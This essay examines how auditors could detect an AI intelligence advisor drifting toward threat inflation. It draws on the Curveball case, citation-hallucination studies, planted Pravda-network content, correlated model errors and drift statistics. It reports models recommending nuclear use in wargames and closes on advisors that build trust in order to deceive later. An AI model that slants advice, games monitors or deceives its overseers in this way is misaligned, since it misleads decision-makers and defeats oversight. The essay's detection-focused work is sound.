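
Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He said Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed on his information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, and the CIA could not question him until March 2004.

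Over about two years, American assessments that relied heavily on his reports became much more certain.

| Date | What American intelligence said about Iraq |
|---|---|
| 1999, before Curveball | It was "probably continuing work" on biological weapons |
| December 2000 | Credible reporting "from a single source suggests" production, but nobody could confirm it |
| October 2001 | It "continues to produce" at least three biological agents |
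| September 2002 | "We know" that it has a mobile production capability (the CIA director, to senators) |
| October 2002 | It "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |

The October 2002 estimate attributed its claim about the mobile factories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and three other sources had supplied one each, so the effective number of sources was about 1.06. One of the three, who was associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, was a known fabricator. The DIA had warned about him in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another took back his story in October 2003.

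Some apparent corroboration from foreign agencies relied on Curveball's own testimony. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, although it had doubts about him. That service was also receiving information from him, so its opinion did not add an independent source.

After the invasion, Curveball helped to corroborate his own claims. American-led forces found two trailers in Iraq, and when Curveball saw photographs of them, he identified parts similar to those he had described. A CIA assessment in May 2003 presented the trailers as evidence of a hidden weapons programme. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly hydrogen generators. The CIA formally declared Curveball's reporting a fabrication in May 2004.

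A provenance audit in 2002 could have shown officials how much depended on one source, Curveball. A CIA division chief said a foreign official had warned him that autumn that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed there was plenty of other reporting. An audit would also have shown that the DIA's human intelligence service had never tried to check whether Curveball was truthful. The service considered itself a mere "conduit" and left the question to analysts.

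Counting sources would not have proved that he was lying, though. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile factories used. Analysts discounted this evidence, speculating that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. An auditor who shared the analysts' assumptions could have done the same.

### What American rules already require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, already requires analysts to do some of this work. Its Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires them to add an endnote whenever part of their analysis depends on a source. They should cite the most original source suitable for use and describe anything that affects its quality, such as its access, motives or possible bias.

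The directive also strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of which sources matter most and which meaningfully corroborate each other. Such a summary would have been very useful in the case of Curveball.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to separate reported facts from their own assumptions and to explain changes in their judgments. Daily crisis reports must note any changes but need not confirm that a judgment has stayed the same. A slow drift could go unreported because the directive's scale uses "very unlikely" for probabilities from 5 to 20 percent. An advisor whose estimate rose by a quarter of a percentage point a week could use the same phrase for more than a year.

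Neither directive mentions AI. Federal News Network reports that a separate standard on public and commercial information, ICS 206-01, has covered AI-generated reporting since December 2024, when it replaced a non-public text from 2017. According to a guide by Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so analysts must give readers enough detail to judge its output. The checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* includes the model's version and settings, the origin of its training data and measures of its accuracy. A sample citation from Babel Street, a company that advises analysts on the standard, includes the whole prompt.

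The new standard also helps with tracing. According to Pangea Research, if a data provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and how it has been changed. In the example above, such a citation would have connected the database entry to the satellite photograph.

These rules work best when a human analyst uses an AI tool and cites it. They work less well when the AI is the author, as with the CIA report that Semafor described in April 2026. ODNI's directive on AI, Directive 505, dates to January 2025, according to FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of the published rules. On analytic bias, ODNI refers readers to Directive 203, which it wrote for human analysts. Directive 206 applies only to the types of product that agencies list, so an ambassador who asked an AI advisor questions might get answers with no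 citations.

### How often do AI tools cite badly?

AI research tools have often cited web pages that don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links from ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the links did not open. For 3 to 13 percent, the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy either, so the pages had probably never existed.

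The two agents that wrote long research reports invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for models that only searched the web, so more citations didn't mean better ones. This problem is largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave three somewhat newer models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links in their final answers fell below 1 percent. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent, often because websites blocked it, but most of those pages turned out to exist. An agency that checks citations against its own database should have less trouble.

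Many people evidently don't check that the references they cite exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were to works that don't exist. The invented references disproportionately credited scholars who were male or already prominent, so even accidental errors can lean in one direction. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between models that invent a paper and those that name a real one but get its details wrong. An auditor should record these errors separately, because a reference with wrong details may still lead to genuine evidence.

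A real document may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, almost every cited paper existed, but 15.9 percent of 4,649 real citations did not support their claims. At that rate, about two of the twelve citations in the example would not support theirs. The true rate may be lower, because the AI judge read only titles and abstracts and could have missed support in the full text.

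Some errors arise when several AI agents work on the same report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems in which some agents search, others take notes and another assembles the final text. They compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received, and counted unsupported claims and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

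Agents that summarised one document at a time usually made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, only 3.8 percent of the extracted snippets had any. But when the same system's search agent summarised several documents together, 62 percent of its sentences had mistakes, as did 70.8 percent of those by the agent that wrote research notes.

The agent that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in it. Roughly 31 percent of that agent's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes. These figures are approximate because the automated judge agreed with human annotators on only 76 percent of 50 sampled sentences. Still, they suggest that an auditor should save the notes agents pass to one another as well as the final brief, since a caveat or a source's name could disappear whenever one agent passes its work to another or writes the brief.

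All of the measurements above come from web research and science, and nobody has published comparable figures for classified intelligence. These measurements also don't show whether alarming claims have worse citations than reassuring ones, which is what an auditor looking for threat inflation most needs to know.

### Sources planted for machines to find

An AI advisor with no aim of its own can still inflate a threat if someone plants alarming material where it searches for information. Pravda, a Russian network of websites, republishes pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. It publishes so much, for so few human readers, that some researchers suspect the material is meant for AI systems.

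In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review found that only about 5 percent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. About 8 percent referred to the network's sites, mainly on subjects that few other sources covered.

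The two results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions, and both concern outdated models. But the gaps in coverage should worry an agency, because it often asks about obscure subjects. If hardly anyone has written about a remote missile base, a few planted articles could make up most of what an advisor finds.

A provenance audit has a better chance of revealing planted material than rerunning old case files, which would miss it because it is in the new evidence. If 300 websites carry the same story, the auditor can treat them as one source and look for who published it first. This is harder if the network publishing the story uses AI to rewrite every copy, because the copies no longer share wording. The auditor then has to rely on who owns the sites and when each version appeared.

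Governments faced planted human sources long before AI. The CIA concluded that the Iraqi National Congress had directed an informant who reported a possible new nuclear facility in Iraq. The WMD Commission found that sources linked to the group had little effect on the overall assessments, even though two of them were fabricators. Curveball apparently did more harm than this organised effort to influence the Americans, but the CIA found no evidence that anyone had directed him and suspected that he had lied to obtain permanent asylum.

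### Measuring drift in the sources

A single provenance audit shows how well the advisor supported one brief. Repeating the audit on a random sample of briefs every few months shows whether that support is changing. The following figures are invented.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per alarming claim | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Independent originals per alarming claim | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Independent originals per reassuring claim | 2.4 | 2.5 |
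| Citations that lead to the advisor's own earlier briefs | 5% | 20% |

The evidence behind the advisor's alarming claims has become thinner, though a casual reader would probably think the sourcing had improved because each claim now has six citations instead of four. The advisor now also cites itself much more often, so what looks like confirmation could be an old worry repeated.

The most useful comparison is between alarming and reassuring claims. If the rival had arrested some informants, the number of original sources would probably have fallen for both kinds of claim. Here it fell only for the alarming ones, which suggests that the advisor now accepts less evidence for bad news. Analysts at Central Command suspected their leaders of requiring more evidence for bad news than for good news, but nobody checked by comparing the number of original sources.

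The smallest change an auditor could detect depends on the number of claims. Suppose each year's sample contains 200 alarming and 200 reassuring claims, about four of each per weekly brief, and the number of originals per claim has a standard deviation of 1.2. The auditor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about half an original in the gap between the two kinds of claim. The change in the table is 0.9, so the audit would very probably detect it. But weekly briefs often repeat the same claims. If only 50 of each kind were distinct, the smallest detectable change would double to about one original, and the audit could miss this drift.

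The auditor should also track the kinds of sources the advisor uses. Suppose anonymous informants rise from 10 to 30 percent of the original sources behind alarming claims, while satellite photographs become less common. The evidence would be harder to check, even if the number of original sources stayed the same. Records of each source's past errors can also show whether the advisor has come to rely more on sources that have often exaggerated.

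Some of these changes are innocent. A new informant inside the rival's army may know more than the old ones, and may mostly have bad news. Reassuring claims may also be easier to confirm, since one photograph can show that a warhead store is quiet, but a secret plan leaves little to photograph. The auditor should therefore compare claims of the same type, such as those about troop movements, and check whether the advisor rejected similar evidence that was reassuring.

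### What the citations can't show

Secrecy can prevent an auditor from tracing a claim to its original source. An allied service may refuse to identify its informant, and two code names in different agencies' files may belong to the same person. The auditor's count of independent original sources is then only an upper limit. Outside auditors may have even less information, because agencies remove citations from the versions they publish and sometimes from copies with a lower classification.

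Some of the evidence may no longer exist. ODNI requires agencies to keep records of changeable sources, such as web pages and chat transcripts, for at least a year. For estimates that cover a set period, agencies must keep them for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. An auditor looking for a two-year drift in weekly briefs could find that the sources for the first year are gone.

A brief's citations also don't show what else the advisor read. Directive 206 doesn't require analysts to list everything they read, and it doesn't allow them to add references merely to show how widely they searched. A log of what the advisor read would fill much of this gap, but it would not cover what the model learned in training, which may influence a judgment without being traceable to any document.

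Finally, the advisor may reach a conclusion first and find citations for it afterwards. The rules make this possible in an emergency by letting an agency send out a brief without its full sourcing and reissue it with the citations within 30 days. The advisor's log can show whether it opened a document before or after it wrote the claim. An auditor can also remove the cited documents from the case file and ask the advisor for a new assessment. If the estimate stays at 30 percent without any of the twelve documents, the citations probably weren't the reason for it, although the advisor may have had other evidence that it didn't cite.

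## Can other analysts or models expose the drift?

An auditor who removes documents from the advisor's file learns which evidence the advisor's judgment depends on, but not whether anyone else would reach the same judgment. To test that, the auditor can give the evidence to a comparator, which is a second analyst, team or model that assesses the same question separately, and track the gap between the two scores over time.

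Both assessors have the same evidence, so the level of threat it warrants is the same for both. Subtracting one score from the other removes that level and leaves only drift and noise:

gap = (advisor's drift − comparator's drift) + (advisor's noise − comparator's noise)

Suppose the advisor's score for a rival rises from 20 to 40 over two years, while the comparator's rises from 22 to 34. Because both scores rose, much of the advisor's increase is probably real. But the advisor's score went from 2 points below the comparator's to 6 points above it, which leaves 8 points of the 20-point increase unexplained. This comparison uses new evidence, unlike a test on old case files, so it could reveal a slant that appears only in a new kind of crisis.

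### Why a similar comparator helps, and what it hides

Two assessors often make the same mistakes. Both might overreact to a large exercise one week, for example, and both scores would then be too high. If each assessor's errors have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them is r (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the gap has a variance of s² + s² − 2rs². Its standard deviation is therefore

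s√(2(1 − r))

The more similar the assessors are, the less the gap varies by chance. The table assumes that s is 10 points, that errors in one week are unrelated to errors in the next, and that the auditor compares one year of weekly briefs with the following year. The last column gives the smallest change in the gap that the auditor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

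| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the gap | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 points | 7.8 points |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.77 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

A comparator very similar to the advisor is more likely to drift with it, even though the similarity makes it look ideal. If both models come to read exercises as preparation for war and each adds 10 points to its estimates, the gap between them doesn't change. If the advisor drifts by 20 points and the comparator by 15, the auditor sees a drift of only 5 points. This could easily happen if both models learn from the same officials' ratings, or if the agency replaces them with successors that inherit the same bias.

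The best comparator depends on where the auditor thinks a drift might come from.

| Comparator | Slant it could reveal | Slant it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor's first version, kept unchanged | One that came from later updates or readers' ratings | One that was there from the start |
| The current model without the agency's instructions and background notes | One that came from the instructions or notes | One in the model itself |
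| A model from another developer | One that came from a single developer's changes | One that both models learned from similar training data |
| Analysts at another agency | One peculiar to AI models | One that came from assumptions or political pressure common to both agencies |

An unchanged model can't drift, but it can become out of date. After two years it may assess a new type of missile wrongly, so the gap between its assessments and the advisor's could widen even if the advisor hasn't drifted.

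The gap also doesn't show which assessor has changed. With two comparators, the auditor can check whether the advisor is moving away from both while they stay close to each other. If so, the advisor has probably changed, unless both comparators have drifted in the same direction.

### How much is agreement between models worth?

An agency might ask three other models about an alarming brief and feel reassured when they all agree with it. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The effective number of comparators is

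k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the actual number. The formula compares how much the average of k correlated errors varies with how much an average of independent ones would. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, this comparison is exact only if every assessor's errors vary by the same amount. Three comparators with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2, and even a thousand would count as only 1.3.

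Plenty of evidence shows that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

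*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy, because accurate models have fewer chances to disagree, and applied it to 130 models. Even with this adjustment, more capable models made more similar mistakes. When a model graded other models' answers, it also gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for their accuracy. A comparator should therefore write its own assessment instead of grading the advisor's, because it might approve a brief containing mistakes it would have made itself.

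The study closest to an advisor's work is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). It tested three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that someone who consults all three is barely better off than someone who consults one.

That conclusion is too strong, because part of the correlation comes from how Spiro measures errors. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the event happens, every forecast below 100 percent is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above zero is too high, so any two forecasters' errors will tend to have the same sign. If two people separately pick random numbers between 0 and 100 percent, and half the events happen, the correlation between their errors will be 0.75. The models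 did much better than random guessing, but we can learn little from a correlation of 0.77 alone about how much bias they share.

The direction of the errors is better evidence. On average, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes," by between 7 and 14 percentage points overall and by about 7 points on geopolitical questions. If "yes" meant an attack, three such models could all exaggerate the danger and still agree. A constant exaggeration wouldn't hide a later drift by the advisor, but the models' agreement would be poor evidence that the advisor's estimate was right.

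Models also share errors on questions without yes-or-no answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. The average correlation between their errors was 0.83, though it fell to 0.60–0.69 after adjustments for extreme quantities and for a general trend with size.

### Are newer models more independent?

Newer models from rival companies still share many mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. An error means choosing the wrong answer, so two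 judges who guessed at random would have an error correlation of about zero.

The fact that some questions are harder for everyone seems to explain little of the correlation between leading models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation hardly changed on one dataset and fell only slightly on another. Using models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini.

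Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families counted as about two independent judges on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong together.

Models may also be growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement beyond chance at 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. However, more of the 2026 models were large commercial ones, which could explain some of the increase.

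An auditor can still find comparators that differ from the advisor. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' forecasts on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate, but removing it hurt the best combination of forecasts more than removing any other model. The study measured similarity by comparing forecasts with each other rather than with the outcomes, which avoids the problem with the 0.77 figure but doesn't show how much bias the models shared.

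Small models may be a better source of variety. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised the figure to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies.

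### Models start from different baselines

Even without drift, two models may give very different answers about the same crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
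|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games without choosing it. Both times, a random accident built into the simulation made its already drastic move more extreme.

Differences like these are harmless if they stay constant, because the auditor is looking for changes in the gap. But Payne also found that circumstances affected the models differently. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Claude's was about 850 in both. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain all of GPT-5.2's increase.

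A real crisis could widen the gap between the advisor's score and the comparator's even if neither assessor had drifted, which is a serious problem for the design. Suppose the comparator's score rises 8 points for every 10 points an honest advisor's score rises. If new evidence raises the advisor's score by 20 points, the comparator's will rise by 16, and the auditor will mistake the 4-point difference for drift. The auditor can correct for this by running both on files from past crises and measuring how strongly each reacts.

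The auditor needs to measure the gap between models separately for each subject. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear scenarios. In crises, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, but none did on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, so a gap measured for one country may not hold for another.

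Jensen and colleagues also ran every prompt five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The auditor should therefore average several runs of both the comparator and the advisor.

Language can matter as much as the choice of model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisors to a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it did so in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five of the other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

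The language a model reasoned in seemed to matter most. In the game the country was already winning, Claude launched 93 percent of the time when an English prompt told it to reason in English, and 37 percent of the time when an otherwise identical prompt told it to reason in Japanese. An agency that started giving its advisor untranslated reports might change the gap between the two assessors by accident, so the auditor should record the working language and keep it the same for both.

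These three studies measured what models would do in a crisis, not how dangerous they rated a rival, so they are only indirect evidence about threat scores. But models also disagree when they rate a text. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), ratings from newer OpenAI and Google models had a correlation of 0.92 for the sentiment of transcripts, but only 0.73 for how clearly managers had expressed themselves. A threat score probably requires at least as much judgment as a clarity rating.

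### Can human analysts do better?

Human analysts don't share an AI advisor's training, so their mistakes may differ more from the advisor's than another model's would. But they can have strong biases of their own, as the United States found in 1976.

In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outside experts review the secret evidence behind official estimates of Soviet power. The most famous panel, chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It concluded that the CIA had chronically underestimated the Soviet threat and that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. It predicted that the Soviets would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they actually had 235 by then.

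Garthoff later judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong. On several important points where Team B "corrected" the official estimates, it always made the danger look greater. Pipes continued to defend the panel's central claim that Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy. The political scientist Richard Betts noted that hardly anyone had disputed that Soviet war plans were offensive. In his view, Team B confused how the Soviets would fight a war with whether they wanted one.

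An auditor who compared the CIA with Team B would have concluded that the CIA was complacent, and an advisor could have inflated the Soviet threat considerably and still looked moderate. This was likely because Team B consisted largely of people who already believed that the United States was underestimating the Soviets. The gap between the CIA and Team B later narrowed, partly because the next official estimate moved toward Team B's view.

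A hawkish team could still help detect drift if its standards stayed the same for years, because the auditor would track changes in the gap between the team's assessments and the advisor's rather than its size. Team B was a single exercise, so it could not have served this purpose.

Political pressure can also change analysts' standards. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, November 2026) reported that the flow of intelligence to Congress and within the government had slowed and sometimes stopped. In the same report, carried by NDTV as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, officials said some analysts avoided contradicting the White House because they feared retaliation. The officials didn't say which subjects this affected.

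Analysts have reasons to fear speaking up. The Trump administration revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials in August 2025, according to *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (Axios, 2025). Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, argues in *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) that analysts are learning from firings and lost clearances to stay silent.

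Some analysts have held to their conclusions under pressure. Just Security describes a 2025 assessment that the chief of staff to the director of national intelligence wanted revised so that nobody could use it against the director or the president. The new version had softer language but kept the original judgment. Within days of its release, the director fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy. An auditor who compared only the main judgments of the two versions would have seen no effect of the pressure, but the fired officials' successors might well be more cautious.

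This kind of pressure could mislead an audit in either direction. Frightened analysts might raise their threat scores along with the advisor's if leaders wanted a confrontation, so the gap between the two sets of scores would stay the same. If leaders wanted calm, the analysts might lower their scores and make an honest advisor look alarmist.

Analysts also stop being independent once they read the advisor's drafts. If an analyst's score is halfway between their own view and the advisor's figure, then when the advisor drifts up by 20 points, the analyst's score will rise by 10, and an auditor comparing the two will see only half of the drift. The CIA plans to put AI co-workers into all of its analytic platforms, so it may soon be hard to find analysts there who haven't seen a model's draft.

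There is little direct evidence on how much AI forecasts sway experts. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The site's forecasts moved toward the forecasts the models would have produced, but new information about the outcomes could explain the movement. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a real effect. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models in the study, and probably had less reason to defer to AI than a busy analyst would.

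### What independence would require

The comparator should submit its score before it sees the advisor's, and the agency should store both where neither assessor can change them. The comparator also shouldn't receive the advisor's earlier briefs, because they would pass on any drift in them.

The comparator should assess some questions twice, first with the advisor's file and then with evidence it finds itself. If the gap between its assessments and the advisor's grows only when the comparator does its own search, the advisor's choice of evidence is the likely cause. If the gap also grows when both use the same file, the advisor probably interprets the evidence differently.

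Auditors should measure how similar two models are before relying on them, since models from different companies can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both got wrong, though the two had no publicly stated connection.

An agency probably needs at least two model comparators. One that closely resembles the advisor can reveal small drifts unique to the advisor. A very different one has a better chance of revealing a drift that the advisor and the first comparator share, but only if the drift is large. With a correlation of 0.07 and the same assumptions as in the first table, the smallest detectable change is about 7.5 points. It would be larger if the second comparator were a small model with bigger errors.

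Human analysts used for comparison need a separate chain of command. The officials who read and rate the advisor's briefs should not be able to choose, promote or fire these analysts. The team should include people who disagree with one another about the rival, and its members should leave at different times. New members should also score some old files, so that the auditor doesn't mistake a change of staff for drift.

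These analysts would also have to work without AI drafts, even though AI tools might make them more accurate. The agency could limit this burden by asking them to assess one randomly chosen brief a month. But with 12 comparisons a year instead of 52, the smallest change the auditor could detect would roughly double.

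## How slow a drift could escape notice?

Whether an auditor compares an AI advisor with other analysts or with its own past, detecting a slow drift depends on how far back the comparison goes. A slow drift can go unnoticed for years if the auditor only looks back a few months. Comparing against a fixed starting point eventually reveals even a very slow drift, and the slower the drift, the less the score has risen by the time the auditor finds it.

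### A tenth of a point a week

Suppose an advisor scores the threat from a rival from 0 to 100 every week, and the auditor has removed the effect of changes in the real danger, perhaps by subtracting a comparator's score. The remaining figures have noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about a third of them fall more than 10 points from the average. The advisor's scores also drift upward by 0.1 points a week.

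An obvious check is to compare each quarter's average with the previous quarter's. The score rises by 1.3 points in 13 weeks, but the difference between two quarterly averages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/13), or about 3.9 points. An auditor who wants few false alarms might act only on a difference of three standard errors, which is almost 12 points. The drift produces a difference of only a third of a standard error, and waiting doesn't help, because the expected difference between consecutive quarters stays at 1.3 points. After ten years the score would have risen by 52 points, probably without triggering an alarm.

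The simplest remedy is to compare every quarter with the first one. The expected gap then grows by 1.3 points per quarter and reaches 11.7 points, nearly three standard errors, in the tenth quarter.

A trend test is faster because it uses every week. The auditor fits a straight line through all the scores since a fixed starting date and asks whether its slope is larger than chance would produce. If σ is the noise and n the number of weeks, the slope has a standard error of about σ√12 / n^1.5. A drift of b points a week therefore reaches three standard errors after

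n = (3 × σ × √12 / b)^(2/3) weeks

With σ = 10 and b = 0.1, the figure in brackets is 1,039 and n is about 103 weeks, by which time the score has risen about 10 points. On average, the slope reaches the threshold at that point, so a test at week 103 has only an even chance of raising an alarm. The test needs about 121 weeks for an 80 percent chance.

Reducing the noise would let the auditor detect the drift much sooner. Averaging the scores of 11 fixed case files each week would cut the noise from 10 points to 3 if the errors in those scores were unrelated, and the drift would then reach three standard errors after about 46 weeks. The table applies the formula to other rates.

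| Drift per week | Noise of 10: weeks needed | Noise of 10: rise by then | Noise of 3: weeks needed | Noise of 3: rise by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 476 | 4.8 points | 213 | 2.1 points |
| 0.05 | 163 | 8.1 | 73 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 103 | 10.3 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 13.9 | 25 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 17.5 | 16 | 7.9 |

A drift of 0.01 points a week would take nine years to detect, but would have added less than 5 points by then. The advisor in the opening example drifted by about a quarter of a point a week. With noise of 3 points, a trend test would have detected that drift after about 25 weeks, when the advisor's estimate of the chance of a nuclear alert had risen from 5 to only about 11 percent.

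These figures hold only if each week's noise is independent of the next week's. Real crises last for weeks, and an advisor that overreacts to one will probably do so in several briefs in a row. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.5, the 103-week figure rises to about 148 weeks. The auditor should measure this correlation in the advisor's early record and allow for it, because otherwise a single long crisis could look like a trend.

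Agencies will also be tempted to reset the baseline when they adopt a new model or scale, or appoint a new head of analysis. Some monitoring systems reset it automatically by comparing each score with the average of the past year. Under a drift of 0.1 points a week, the gap from that average levels off at about 2.7 points, however long the drift continues. Because resetting the baseline hides earlier drift, the auditor should keep the original and correct it for any difference between the old and new versions on the same files.

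### Adding up small excesses

Factories have long used the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, to notice when a machine slips slightly out of adjustment. The auditor keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed the baseline:

new total = old total + score − baseline − allowance, or 0 if that is negative

The allowance absorbs ordinary ups and downs. Suppose the baseline is 40, the allowance is 2.5, and the next four scores are 45, 38, 52 and 47. The first adds 2.5 to the total. The second would take it to −2, so the total returns to 0. The third takes it to 9.5 and the fourth to 14. The auditor investigates when the total passes a threshold chosen in advance.

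A lower threshold catches drift sooner but produces more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for noise of 10 points, an allowance of 2.5 and a baseline the auditor knows exactly.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to catch a drift of 0.1 a week | Rise by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 2.7 years | 37 weeks | 3.7 points |
| 80 | 14 years | 52 weeks | 5.2 |
| 110 | 66 years | 62 weeks | 6.2 |

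Raising the threshold from 50 to 110 makes false alarms about 24 times rarer and delays detection by only 25 weeks. The higher threshold matters most for an agency that watches many rivals. With 20 separate series, a threshold of 80 would produce a false alarm about every eight months, and after a few of those the staff might stop taking alarms seriously. A threshold of 110 would produce a false alarm about every three years. If even that is too often, e-values can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM will always raise one eventually.

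The CUSUM looks much faster than the trend test partly because it assumes a known baseline. An auditor who estimates the baseline from one year of weekly scores will typically be wrong by about 1.4 points. If the estimate is too low by that much, a threshold of 80 will produce a false alarm every 3.6 years instead of every 14. A longer baseline period reduces the problem, provided the advisor wasn't already drifting during it.

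The two tests also miss different kinds of drift. If the advisor's scores rise by 5 points and then stay there, a trend line gradually flattens, but the CUSUM total keeps growing by about 2.5 points a week and passes 80 after about 29 weeks on average. An auditor can easily run both tests, as long as the thresholds allow for the extra false alarms.

### Advisors who earn trust and spend it

The arithmetic so far applies to steady drift. But an advisor with a persistent aim might be accurate for years and slant its advice only when that mattered most. Economists have studied this possibility in human advisors since the 1980s.

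Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who must decide whether to trust an advisor with uncertain motives. The listener can judge only by the advisor's actions, so the advisor becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when the advisor gains by using that reputation to deceive. Anderson and Smith (2013), in *Dynamic Deception*, summarise the result as showing that an advisor who would gain from deceiving the listener today may still tell the truth, because doing so creates better opportunities to lie later.

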